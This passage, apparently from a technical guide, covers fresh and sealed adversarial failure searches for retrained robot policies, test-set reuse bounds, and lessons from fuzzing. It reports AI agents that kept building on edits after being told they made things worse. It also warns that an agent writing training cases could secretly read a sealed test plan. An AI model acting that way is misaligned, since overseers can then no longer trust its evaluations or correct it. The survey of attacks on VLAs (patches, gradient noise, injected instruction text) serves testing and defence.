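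The researchers trained 54 adversaries with various values of λ. They plotted each one by how natural its movements were and how badly the robot did, then joined the outermost points into a curve called the frontier. The area under the frontier is the robot's score, and lower is better. They hand-picked the adversaries that did the most harm with moderately natural movements and retrained the robot with them in 15% of its practice. When they ran the search again on the retrained policy, the score fell from 0.630 to 0.473. The robot still succeeded every time with the original person.

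This was a fresh search with the original algorithm, and it found that the retrained policy was about a quarter better by this measure but still had failures. It is hard to judge how much of the difference is due to chance, because He and colleagues report only one score per policy and acknowledge that the frontier is partly random. A method called PALM, which trains the robot with more varied people, scored 0.668, slightly worse than the ordinary policy, but without repeated runs we can't tell whether that gap is real either. Each frontier took 648 processor-core hours, so repeating it a few times would have been feasible.

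Random tests would not have been a good substitute for the search, as a study of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot shows. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary to disturb the robot's sensors and motors only when the robot was vulnerable, for instance as it stepped from flat ground onto stairs. They compared three policies in simulation, with the same limits on random disturbances and attacks.

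| Training of the policy | Survived random disturbances | Survived learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The policy trained on random disturbances survived nearly all the random tests but none of the attacks. Its score on the random tests was only 3 points below that of the policy trained on attacks, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

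The 95.7% is harder to interpret. During training, the researchers alternated between updating the adversary and updating the policy, and they don't say whether they trained a new adversary once the policy was finished. If they reused the adversary from training, the figure comes from a replay test, and Gleave's runner did about as well in its replay test before losing to a new opponent. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from the real robot. On slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, the policy trained on attacks succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 of 100 for the policy trained on random disturbances. Training on attacks therefore did more than help the policy resist one adversary, although nobody searched for its failures on those surfaces.

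### Recent robot papers rarely run a separate search

Robot papers from 2026 often search for failures repeatedly, but few report a search that began after the last retraining and whose findings stayed out of training. *SPHINX* comes close because it searches each new version of the driving policy, but its findings go back into training, and its generator concentrates on weaknesses it has already diagnosed. This makes training efficient, but the search is less likely to find new kinds of weakness. A held-out test of the final policy in either *SPHINX* or *RoboCoEvo* would require one more search whose findings are not used for training.

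An attack that adapts to the defence can do much better than a replay of the old one. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents wrote attack and defence programs for a simulated humanoid over eight generations. The defences checked the robot's sensor readings and commands without retraining its policy. After the defending agents set a threshold for suspicious readings, a later attack added errors small enough to stay below it. In 90 episodes that each paired a defence with an attack known to work on the undefended robot, the robot reached its goal 11 times.

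*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) tests VLAs on a real robot arm against printed patches, which are images designed to disrupt the policy's vision. The patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and a defence learned on other tasks raised it to 45.8%. This is a good test of whether a defence carries over to a new task, but a fresh search would also design new patches against the defended policy.

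Separate searches are probably rare partly because they take so much computing. In the nine rounds of Go, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as retraining the program. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) avoids this during training by generating a set of disturbances once, against the base policy, and reusing them throughout. This is sensible for training, but a team that also tests with those disturbances is running a replay test.

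Software is less of an obstacle. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) comes with a toolkit, advrl, that can train several kinds of adversary against a chosen policy. The toolkit saves the policy settings, attack settings and random seeds, so another team can repeat the search.

### A fresh search in two arms

The Go results suggest searching from two starting points, and the experiments with walking robots show why the base policy should be searched in the same way as the retrained one. The procedure therefore has four searches, all with the same budget.

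| | From scratch | From the old failures |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | How easily the search finds failures that we know exist | How much worse the known failures can get with more searching |
| Retrained policy | Whether failures remain anywhere within the bounds | Whether variants of the old failures still work |

The team first freezes the retrained policy and any software that filters its observations or actions. If the developers correct something during the search, the earlier and later rollouts come from different systems, and the search has to start again.

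In the condition that starts from scratch, the team gives the adversary random initial weights and no data from the old search. A search that proposes fixed situations, such as mug shapes, must return to its original starting distribution and discard anything it learned about the base policy. Q-DEG, for example, would need a new grid based on the retrained network's activity.

The other arm of the search starts from the old adversary's weights, or from the old failures and slightly changed versions of them. It looks for failures close to those that retraining was supposed to fix. In the gripper example, it would start from the forty mugs and might find that a handle with a bulge at the top still slips. An attacker who knew the old failures would probably start from them too.

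An equal budget means the same number of new rollouts for each search. The team should separately state how many rollouts it took to find the old failures, because a search that starts from them benefits from that earlier work. It should also put the same effort into tuning each search. Settings tuned for weeks on the base policy may work poorly on the retrained one, which would make the retrained policy look more robust than it is.

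Tseng and colleagues propose a way to express the outcome as a cost, which suits this comparison well. Adapted to robots, it is

$$C_q(\pi) = \min_{f}\{\text{rollouts that search } f \text{ needs to push the success rate of } \pi \text{ below } q\}$$

Nobody can calculate the minimum number of rollouts needed to find a failure, because it depends on every possible search. Each successful search gives an upper limit, since a better search might need fewer rollouts. A team can still compare how many rollouts the same search needs on the original and retrained policies.

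Suppose the gripper team gives each search 2,000 rollouts and sets q at 50%. On the base policy, the search from scratch finds a mug with a success rate below 50% after 300 rollouts. On the retrained policy, it needs 1,500, five times as many, but still finds a failure within its 2,000 rollouts. If the other search arm needs only 100 rollouts to find a mug that slips, retraining has fixed the forty mugs without fixing very similar ones. The team should repeat every search with several seeds, since a single pair of results could easily be due to luck. With five seeds, the four searches take 40,000 rollouts.

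Before comparing the policies, the team measures each failure again in new rollouts and also tests the base policy on the failures found in the retrained policy. If neither search finds a failure in the retrained policy, but the search from scratch regularly finds one in the base policy, the team can report that this search no longer finds failures within 2,000 rollouts. If the search from scratch also finds no failures in the base policy, which is known to drop forty mugs, it is too weak for its result on the retrained policy to mean anything.

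## What to fix and seal before retraining, and how to keep later rounds held out

Before retraining starts, the team has to decide which parts of the later search to hold out, because it is hard to prove afterwards which algorithms, seeds or perturbation families the trainers had already tried.

The test plan has an open part and a sealed part. The trainers may know the task, the definition of failure and the bounds of the families they train on, but not which searches the testers will run.

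### The steps in order

The team first writes down a claim that a result could contradict. For the gripper, it might be: "A search algorithm that took no part in training, given 2,000 rollouts and five seeds, finds no mug within the bounds that the retrained policy drops more than half the time." Without a written claim, people tend to fit one to the results. If the policy copes with new handle shapes but drops wet mugs, they might claim only that it is robust to changes in shape. A claim that covers fewer families than the rollout logs do is a sign that this has happened.

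Next, the team fixes the task, the perturbation bounds and the definition of failure. For example, *LLMs as MDP Designers* counts a simulated humanoid as successful if it completes 16 seconds without an early end, its base never drops below 0.60 metres, and it averages at least 0.50 metres per second. The gripper team would need to say how high the mug must rise and how long the grip must hold.

Small differences in scoring rules, such as the time limit, can change a policy's score. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, reran four policies on a simulated block-stacking test with the standard time limit. Some of their scores differed from the published ones, and they explain that the published results for several of the policies used longer, easier limits. The team can check whether its own rules have changed by rescoring the base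 policy's saved rollouts under the current rules and comparing the result with the original score.

The team then divides its algorithms, seeds, families and testers into a training side and a sealed side (later sections explain how to choose them). Anything used to find or create training failures goes on the training side, even if it found nothing. Someone who does no training should keep the sealed side. Without this division, the team can wait for the results and then call whichever search found the fewest failures "held out". This relabeling will be visible if the supposedly sealed algorithm or family appears in the training logs.

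The search budget and the stopping rule are the next things to fix before retraining. If the gripper team stops after 1,400 rollouts, it misses a failure that the search would have found after 1,500. Unequal budgets for the two policies, or an odd total such as 1,400, are reasons to ask how the team chose its budgets.

Stopping early also distorts success rates. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and the policy's true success rate is 80%. The policy passes a test of 40 rollouts about 8% of the time. If the team may also stop after 20 rollouts when the score is at least 90%, the policy passes 22% of the time. There are valid rules for stopping early, but the team has to choose one before testing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides a rule for comparing two policies that needs few trials when one is clearly better and more when they are close. *Beyond Binary Success*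 (2026) extends this approach to scores other than success or failure.

Training needs written rules too, especially if an AI agent runs it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents edited robot programs over many sessions. In pilot runs, they kept building on edits after being told the edits had made things worse. The researchers added a rule for undoing such edits based only on training episodes, and kept five separate validation instances for deciding when a run had reached its target.

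The team now records the whole plan with a date, so that others can later check whether its predictions came before the results. If the oldest copy of the plan is newer than the first test result, the predictions were probably written afterward. To keep part of the plan sealed, the team can give the trainers a checksum of the file, which is a short string computed from its contents. With a secure method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly alter the file and keep the same checksum. The plan should include a long random string, because otherwise a trainer could guess likely plans and compare their checksums.

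After retraining, the team freezes the policy and records its checksum before any sealed search begins. The checksum should cover the network's weights and any software that scales its inputs or adjusts its actions. If the checksum differs at the end of the search, someone changed the system partway through.

A rollout that changes on a second run is weaker evidence of tampering, because different hardware can also change it. Jiang and colleagues ran one policy with the same seed and starting state on two computers that had the same type of graphics card but different processors. The simulated states began to differ at the first step, the robot's actions at step 58, and the outcome signals at step 88. Repeated runs on the same computer were identical, so the team should record the hardware as well.

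### How sealed material leaks

Two search algorithms with different names may share code. If both call the same function to reshape mug handles, and that function cannot make a handle that bulges at the top, neither search will test one. They may also share starting points, for instance if the sealed search begins from the forty old mugs. The testers can check for overlap by running both searches on the base policy. If both searches find nearly the same failures, the second adds little independence.

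Test cases also commonly leak into training through a shared library of simulated objects. If the trainers and testers both draw from the same sixty mug models, the policy may already have practised with the "new" mugs in the test. Jiang and colleagues showed how much nearby training data can help on SimplerEnv, a simulated test with 24 fixed starting arrangements for each of four tasks. They trained a small network for each task on 120 demonstrations, with objects within 2.5 millimetres of their test positions along each axis. Together, the networks succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts. A model with broad robot training and about forty times as many parameters as each network had a reported score of 92. Comparing file checksums would catch only exact copies, so the testers should measure how far each test case is from the nearest training case.

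The test plan can also influence training even if no one copies a case from it. Someone who has read that the sealed family is wet mugs may add a few slippery objects to the training set because it seems sensible. That may well improve the policy, but the family is no longer held out. An AI agent that writes training cases should have no access to the folder with the plan, because it could read the plan without anyone noticing.

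The most common leak is choosing a checkpoint by its test score. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and a training run may produce dozens. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with no separate validation set, Jiang and colleagues compared the best checkpoint with the last one. Across four groups of tasks, the best averaged 97.6% and the last 95.1%, and the gap within each group ranged from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between checkpoints, but luck alone could produce one this large. If twenty checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and each is tested on 400 independent rollouts, the highest score will exceed the true rate by about 3.7 points on average.

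A team can avoid this by committing in advance to the last checkpoint, or by choosing one with validation cases from the training side. *RACE* (2026) proposes ranking checkpoints without rollouts, using demonstrations kept out of training. Whichever method the team uses, it should send only one checkpoint to the sealed search.

Testers who know which policy they are testing can also bias the results, because they may place objects slightly more helpfully for the policy they expect to win. *RoboArena* (2025) addresses this with double-blind comparisons between pairs of policies, and spreads the comparisons across many institutions so that no single institution can easily sway the ranking.

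### A failure handed back to the trainers is spent

A failure that the testers give to the trainers no longer counts as a held-out test, and its close variants probably don't either. Even if the testers share only a description, such as "it drops mugs with low handles", most of that failure mode can no longer be used for held-out testing.

In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) show how to run repeated rounds openly on this basis. They trained a real robot arm on three precise tasks, including putting a pen into a holder with about one millimetre of clearance. After each round of training, they tested the policy from 50 starting positions and used the positions where it failed as starting points for the next round of training. They usually drew 50 new positions for the next test, but on a cable-routing task they scored 15 policies on one shared set of 50, which makes the rounds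 easier to compare.

The strictest written rules on reuse come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks possible abnormalities in scans, discourages testing a retrained algorithm on old test cases. Developers who want to reuse cases should set a small fixed limit on how often they use each one, log every access, and show only summary results to anyone outside the assessment team. They should also report scores separately for reused and never-used cases, because software that does clearly better on the reused ones may have become tuned to them.

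A robot team could adopt all of these rules, including the separate scores. But the summary results that the FDA allows also carry information about the test, and after enough rounds they can spoil it even if nobody outside has seen its individual cases.

### What each answer reveals

To demonstrate the problem, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. An imaginary analyst kept features that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

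Their remedy is the reusable holdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the test set. One version, Thresholdout, compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that there was no large gap. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. A second version, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions and limits both the number of questions and the number of answers that report a problem.

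In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler mechanism for machine-learning competitions. It shows a new score, rounded, only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best. Competitors therefore learn nothing from small fluctuations, which they could exploit on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this exploit with an attack that submits random answers, keeps the sets that happen to score above average, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers rise on an ordinary leaderboard but do no better than chance on new data.

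Teams that share a test need to count their queries together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Reusing 400 rollouts

Suppose the gripper team draws 400 mugs at random from within the bounds and tests every policy on this fixed set, with one rollout per mug. The team wants to know how far a policy's score can be from its true success rate over all such mugs. For k policies chosen independently of the 400 mugs, Hoeffding's inequality gives

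$$\Pr\left[\text{any of the } k \text{ scores is off by more than } \varepsilon\right] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^{2}n}$$

Here n is the number of rollouts. The factor k comes from a union bound, which adds up the chances of a large error for each policy. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives the error margin at 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The margin is 6.8 points for one policy and 400 rollouts. It rises to 9.1 points for the best of 20 policies, because the bound has to hold for whichever policy scores highest.

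When the trainers use each answer to decide what to do next, the policies are no longer independent of the mugs. Dwork and colleagues handle this by counting the final policies the trainers could reach. Ten pass-or-fail answers can come in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences. If the trainers learn nothing else about the mugs, each sequence leads to one final policy (treating any randomness in training as fixed in advance). The trainers could in principle list all 1,024 policies before the first test, so k is 1,024 and the margin is 11.5 points.

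The same counting works for other kinds of feedback.

| What the trainers learn from the 400 rollouts | Possible final policies | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one policy | 1 | 6.8 points |
| Which of 20 finished policies did best | 20 | 9.1 points |
| Up to ten pass-or-fail answers, ending at the second fail | 56 | 9.8 points |
| Ten pass-or-fail answers | 1,024 | 11.5 points |
| Ten answers from the Ladder, in steps of ten points | up to 184,756 | 14.1 points |
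| Ten exact scores | about 10²⁶ | 28.2 points |

Telling the trainers the exact score each time therefore widens the margin much more than telling them only whether the policy passed. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the team would need about 1,150 rollouts instead of 400 to bring the margin back to 6.8 points.

These margins are worst cases. If the team stops at the first pass, for example, there are only eleven possible final policies and the margin is 8.7 points. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) note in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that successive versions of a model tend to be very similar, so correcting for every branch as if it were unrelated to the others is too cautious. Their methods account for this similarity, which lets a team approve more good updates while still limiting the risk of approving a bad one.

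For a test this small, counting is also more useful than the general theorems. The theorem for Thresholdout requires about a million test cases for ten questions, a tolerance of ten points and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires in their own experiment and still prevented overfitting.

### Why the bound doesn't cover a search

The calculation assumes that the 400 mugs are fixed and that the team drew them without looking at the policy. An adaptive search chooses each mug after seeing how the policy handled the previous ones, so every policy faces different mugs. The search also reports the worst case it found instead of an average. We therefore can't use its 2,000 rollouts as n in the formula.

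We could count each search as one trial and measure the share of searches that find a failure. The seeds would be the fixed test set, and n would be the number of seeds. With five seeds, the margin for a single policy is 61 percentage points. Reaching 6.8 points would take 400 searches, or 800,000 rollouts, and the result would still apply only to that search algorithm.

The bound also protects against memorisation of the test cases, which may be the smaller problem. Jiang and colleagues redrew LIBERO's starting positions with the original generator and found that three policies' scores changed by less than a point. On another benchmark, CALVIN, new task sequences from the official generator also made little difference. But when they moved the blocks to other positions that the training had covered, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. The policies had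 become too specialised in the narrow range the test cases came from, though they had memorised little of the particular cases. A team that only replaces its test cases with similar ones would not detect this specialisation.

### Three ways to run many rounds

The simplest method is to repeat the search with new seeds each round, which requires no new software. If each policy gets five searches of 2,000 rollouts and the team plans six rounds of retraining, the retrained policies need 60,000 rollouts. The base policy needs another 10,000, which the team can reuse each round because neither the algorithm nor the base policy changes. However, the trainers see failures from the same algorithm and the same families every time, so by the later rounds the policy may be robust only to that search.

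Human testers can change between rounds, so they should also attack the base policy in every round. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) used a similar control with language models. Over 20 rounds, people wrote examples to fool either a model that the researchers kept updating or one that stayed the same. Their success rate fell against the updated model but stayed roughly constant against the unchanged one, so the decline was probably not due to the writers getting worse at the task.

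Rotating the families gives a more independent test. The gripper team might search over handle shape in the first round, then wet surfaces, lighting, pushes, camera position and mug weight, one per round. After each round, that family becomes available for training. This takes 120,000 rollouts, because the base policy needs its own searches in every family. Without them, a drop in failures could just mean that this round's family was easier. The team also has to build six families and fix their order in advance, and it has no held-out family left after the sixth round.

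The third method keeps one search sealed until all retraining is over and never returns its results to the trainers. It takes only 20,000 rollouts, half of them on the base policy, and gives the cleanest evidence about the final policy. But the trainers get no help from it, so if they have no other tests, they may go through six rounds of changes that don't work. Extra rounds may not help much anyway. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that progress can stall after only three rounds in a simple model of alternating data collection and training.

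For most teams, the best choice is probably to use new seeds during development and one sealed search at the end, which comes to 90,000 rollouts. If the sealed search finds a serious failure, the team will want to fix it, and usually should, but the repaired policy will then need a new held-out search. It is therefore worth sealing two final searches at the start, with different algorithms or families, and opening the second only if the team has to retrain on failures from the first.

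## Choosing independent search algorithms and seeds

A sealed search adds little if it looks for failures in the same way as the search that supplied the training cases. To choose a different method, a team needs to know how each kind of search works and what it tends to miss.

### How the main kinds of search work

In random sampling, the program draws situations from within the bounds without using earlier results and runs the policy on each. Kim used a variant called Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each parameter into equal slices and draws once from every slice, so the samples don't bunch together. After 20,000 simulated attempts spread over the whole space, Kim ran 10,000 more in the zone where the success rate had been 30% to 70%. All 30,000 took under 14 hours on one graphics card.

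Random sampling is poor at finding failures that need several conditions at once. Suppose a mug slips only if three features of its handle each fall in a particular tenth of their range. One random mug in 1,000 meets all three conditions, so a sample of 2,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one. If the slip requires five such features, the chance drops to 2%. Shi and colleagues tried four kinds of random push on a simulated walking robot and saw no falls in 1,000 trials, but their learned adversary made the same robot fall every time.

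CMA-ES, the best-known evolution strategy, draws each batch of situations from a bell curve. After running the policy on the batch, it moves the centre m of the curve to a weighted average of the situations with the most failures:

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, x_{i}$$

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k situations with the highest failure rates, in descending order. The weights w sum to one and are largest for the highest failure rates. The algorithm also stretches the curve in the directions that led to more failures. This works well if the policy gets gradually worse as the situation changes. If the policy succeeds everywhere nearby, all situations in the batch have the same failure rate and the algorithm has no direction to follow. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the failures it found clustered around a few configurations. Hill climbing, which keeps any small change that makes the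 policy do worse, can get stuck in the same way.

Bayesian optimisation suits tests in which each rollout is expensive, for instance on a real arm. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives a predicted failure score μ(x) and an uncertainty s(x) for every untested situation. A common rule then picks the next test by

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x}\left[\mu(x) + \beta\, s(x)\right]$$

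A larger β favours situations where the model's predictions are less certain. *Where World Models Break* (2026) compared this rule with random search on 12,016 candidate inputs to a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. With 64 tests per run, random search reached the failure threshold in 10.9% of runs and Bayesian optimisation in 40.6%. The method assumes that similar situations give similar results, so it can overlook a failure that occurs only in a tiny region. Its predictions also tend to get worse as the number of parameters grows.

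A learned adversary, which the walking-robot experiments used, can plan a sequence of disturbances. On stairs, one of Shi and colleagues' adversaries turned the robot towards an edge and then made it fall, an attack that a search over fixed situations could not have produced. However, each training run settled on a single attack strategy. The researchers also doubt that a learned adversary is the best choice when a disturbance consists of many numbers, such as errors in the 208 height measurements that one of their controllers received.

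Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of varied failures. In MAP-Elites, a standard version, the algorithm alters a stored situation, runs the policy on it, and keeps the result if its cell of the archive is empty or holds a milder failure. The designers' choice of measure determines which failures count as different. Q-DEG's two numbers capture only about half of the variation in the VLA's network activity, so it can treat two failures as alike even when they differ in the other half.

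Gradient attacks need the policy's weights. They calculate how a small change to each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, would increase the policy's error L, and then move every value a small step α in the harmful direction:

$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)\right)$$

The clip operation keeps the image within the perturbation bound. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks on VLAs with barely visible noise, image patches and strings of text added to the instruction. Gradients make it practical to search over every pixel of an image, which has far too many values for CMA-ES. But the gradient is usually computed only for the robot's next action, not for the physics that follows, and a single wrong action may not ruin the task. Gradient search also can't change the shape of a mug unless the simulator supports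 gradients too.

A language or vision model can also generate situations to test. The team gives it the results so far and a description or picture of the task, asks for new cases, runs them, and adds the outcomes to the next request. Searches for harmful wordings, such as Embodied Red Teaming and Q-DIG, use models this way. A model might produce a case with soap on the handle, which nobody had made a parameter, but it is unlikely to identify the exact curve at which the fingers slip.

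The budgets in this table are rough guides.

| Search | Access to the policy | Typical budget | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ability to run it | 1,000 to 30,000 rollouts | Failures that need several conditions at once |
| CMA-ES | Ability to run it | Thousands of rollouts | Failures far from the ones it has already found |
| Bayesian optimisation | Ability to run it | Tens to hundreds of rollouts | Failures in tiny regions or among many parameters |
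| Learned adversary | Ability to run it in a fast simulator | Millions of simulated time steps | Attacks other than the one it settles on |
| Quality-diversity search | Ability to run it, sometimes its network activity | Thousands of rollouts | Differences that its diversity measure ignores |
| Gradient attack | Network weights | Tens to hundreds of steps per image | Physical changes and errors that build up slowly |
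| Language or vision model | Ability to run it | Tens to hundreds of proposals | Precise numerical combinations |

Corso and colleagues also cover path-planning algorithms, which can build up a damaging sequence of disturbances step by step.

### No algorithm is best on every policy

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three search methods on three policies, which parked a car, kept a humanoid upright and drove a car around a track. All three methods used the same surrogate, a learned model that predicts failures without running the simulator. Ranking scored 3,000 random situations with the surrogate and kept the most promising 50. The genetic algorithm and hill climbing started from failures in the policy's training log and altered them. Each method could test 50 situations in the simulator, and the researchers repeated everything ten times. This table shows the average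 number of new failures.

| Policy | Ranking | Genetic algorithm | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Hill climbing found more than twice as many failures as ranking on the parking policy, but fewer than half as many on the driving policy. A team that had tried only one of these two methods might have misjudged either policy. The genetic algorithm scored low on the driving policy because 33.0 of the 36.8 failures it produced per run were exact copies of failures in the log. A search that starts from the old failures can also waste its budget on copies, so the team should count them separately.

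Guided searches don't always find more faults than random sampling. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), every guided method found more faults than random testing on a simulated two-legged walker. In another environment, MAP-Elites found up to 12% more than random testing, but two other guided methods found 23% and 27% fewer. Including a random sample in every held-out test is therefore sensible, because it takes few rollouts compared with repeated guided searches and shows whether the guidance is helping.

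### What makes two searches independent

Two searches, A and B, are independent if B is no more likely to miss a failure mode that A missed than any other. For a failure mode f drawn at random from those the policy has,

$$\Pr[\text{B misses } f \mid \text{A misses } f] = \Pr[\text{B misses } f]$$

If two searches each miss 30% of the failure modes, together they miss 9% when their misses are independent and 30% when they miss the same modes.

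The names of search algorithms are a poor guide to whether they are independent. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers on fuzzers, which test software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs, and found that 45 had built their tools on the same program, AFL. They also tested DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary method to choose its alterations. When they replaced that method with random choices, they found no significant difference in how much of the target programs it reached.

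The three searches that Zhao and colleagues compared also vary the same 25 numbers, start from the same narrow bell curve around the standard scene, and use the same program to move misplaced objects back to the locations described in the instruction. None of them could find a failure caused by a slippery bowl, because friction is not among the 25 numbers.

The researchers also sampled each number evenly over its whole valid range. π0-FAST failed so consistently in these scenes that the method found no environment with both a success and a failure, and therefore produced no training data for this policy. But as a test, the sampling showed that the policy fails almost everywhere away from the standard scene. Some of those scenes may be impossible for any policy, but this result is still useful, and a search that starts near the standard scene could easily miss it.

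Before sealing an algorithm, the team can compare it with the training search by asking these questions:

- **Objective:** Do both searches maximise the same score? If both ignore situations in which every attempt fails, neither will report them.
- **Parameters:** Do both describe a situation with the same numbers or reshape objects with the same code?
- **Starting point:** Do both begin from the standard scene or the old failures? Zhang and colleagues' RedVLA moves a hazardous object towards the path of the robot's gripper, but it begins only from placements that already caused unsafe behaviour in a stand-in VLA. It may therefore miss hazards that affect only the policy under test.
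- **Surrogate:** Does the same learned model guide both? A surrogate trained on the base policy also goes out of date. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged parking situations on the final version of their policy, and about 60% of the recorded failures had become successes.
- **Filter:** Does the same program reject or repair "invalid" situations? If it wrongly rejects a realistic one, neither search can test it.
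- **Simulator:** Do both rely on the same physics and graphics? In Kim's experiments, a VLA that succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in one simulator failed all 68 industrial scenarios in another. All seven VLAs scored zero there, so a mismatch in the setup may be partly to blame, but one simulator clearly can't stand in for the other.
- **Tuning:** Did anyone adjust the sealed search using the training failures or the retrained policy?

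Two searches can share some of these and still be useful together. Most teams have only one good simulator, for instance, so both searches will usually run in it. The team should record what the searches share, because the result cannot rule out failures that every search would miss for the same reason.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure how much two searches overlap on the base policy, the testers give both the same budget and several seeds. They then group the failures into failure modes without knowing which search found which. A simple measure of overlap is

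$$J = \frac{\text{failure modes that both searches found}}{\text{failure modes that either search found}}$$

This overlap means little without a comparison, because two runs of the same algorithm also differ by chance. The testers should therefore rerun the training search with new seeds and calculate how much the new runs overlap with the original.

Suppose five runs of the gripper team's original search find two failure modes, thick handles and low handles. Five runs with new seeds find the same two, so J is 1. Five runs of a quality-diversity search find thick handles, handles that bulge at the top, and handles that sit too close to the mug. The two searches share one failure mode out of four, so J is 0.25. The quality-diversity search missed the low handles but found two failure modes that ten runs of the original search did not, so it is a good candidate for the sealed search.

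A weak search that finds a single odd failure also has a low overlap with the other search, so the testers should look at how many new failure modes each search adds as well. They have to keep these results from the trainers, or failures such as the bulging handles will end up in the training data. The overlap may change after retraining, because both searches may then find failures that neither reported before.

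If there are too many failures to group by hand, a program can group them roughly as a first pass. Xu and colleagues recorded how each failed attempt unfolded, for instance the height of the humanoid's torso at every moment, and grouped similar recordings with a clustering algorithm. Because the user's choice of the number of groups can change the result, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for every number from 2 to 40. At one of these settings in the driving task, ranking covered 4.8 groups per run and the genetic algorithm covered 1.1. To measure overlap, the testers could pool the failures from both searches and count the groups that contain failures from only one search.

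### How much new seeds can add

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines which situations a search proposes first, or the initial weights of a learned adversary. If one run finds a particular failure with probability q, then n independent runs all miss it with probability

$$(1 - q)^n$$

If each run independently has a probability q = 0.3 of finding the failure, a single run misses it 70% of the time, five runs all miss it 17% of the time, and nine runs all miss it 4% of the time.

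The team rarely knows q, the chance that a single run finds a given failure. If three of ten runs on the base policy found the failure, q could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.65. At 0.07, nine runs would miss the failure about half the time.

The larger problem is that q differs between failures and can be zero. Suppose a search finds each of half the gripper's failure modes with probability 0.6 per run, but cannot reach the other half because of how it reshapes handles. The average probability is 0.3, but the search will miss the second half whether it is run nine times or nine hundred.

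Changing only the seeds is the weakest form of holding out, because it gives a new sample of the failures that the same algorithm can find, and the developers have already trained the policy on failures of that kind.

Changing the search's objective gives the tester more control than changing its seed. Shi and colleagues point out that different seeds can produce different attacks but don't let the tester choose what kind. When they changed the weights in the adversary's reward, they got three kinds of failure: the robot fell over, hit its own front leg with its body, or exceeded the torque limit of a knee motor. The algorithm is still the same, but it can reach failures that the original reward would not have counted.

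### Lessons from fuzz testing

Software researchers have studied how to compare random searches for longer than robotics researchers have. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers and found problems with every evaluation. They then ran the fuzzer AFL and a modified version, AFLFast, 30 times each on several programs. On one program, nm, a single AFL run found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. But the medians over all 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

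Starting points mattered even more. A fuzzer begins from example files, which fuzzing researchers also call seeds, though they are unrelated to random seeds. AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashing inputs in nm when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small valid file. On a video program, a simplified version of AFL found no crashing inputs from an empty file but 5,000 from a generated video. Standard AFL did worse with the video than with the empty file. For the gripper, this means running the search from several mugs as well as with several random seeds.

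The length of the runs can also change the result. In another test on nm, AFLFast was ahead after 6 hours, with a median of 4 crashing inputs compared with 0 for AFL. After 24 hours, AFL led 14 to 8. A robot team should therefore plot the failures found against the number of rollouts, and check on the base policy whether new failure modes are still appearing when the budget runs out.

Researchers agree less about the number of runs. Klees and colleagues used 30, and *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) still follows them. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten, but 55% of the papers they reviewed used fewer in at least one experiment. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that the ranking of fuzzers changed between 10 and 30 runs, and advises teams with little computing time to choose more runs over longer ones. By contrast, *Evaluating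 Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports that cutting runs from 20 to 5 barely affected its benchmark scores.

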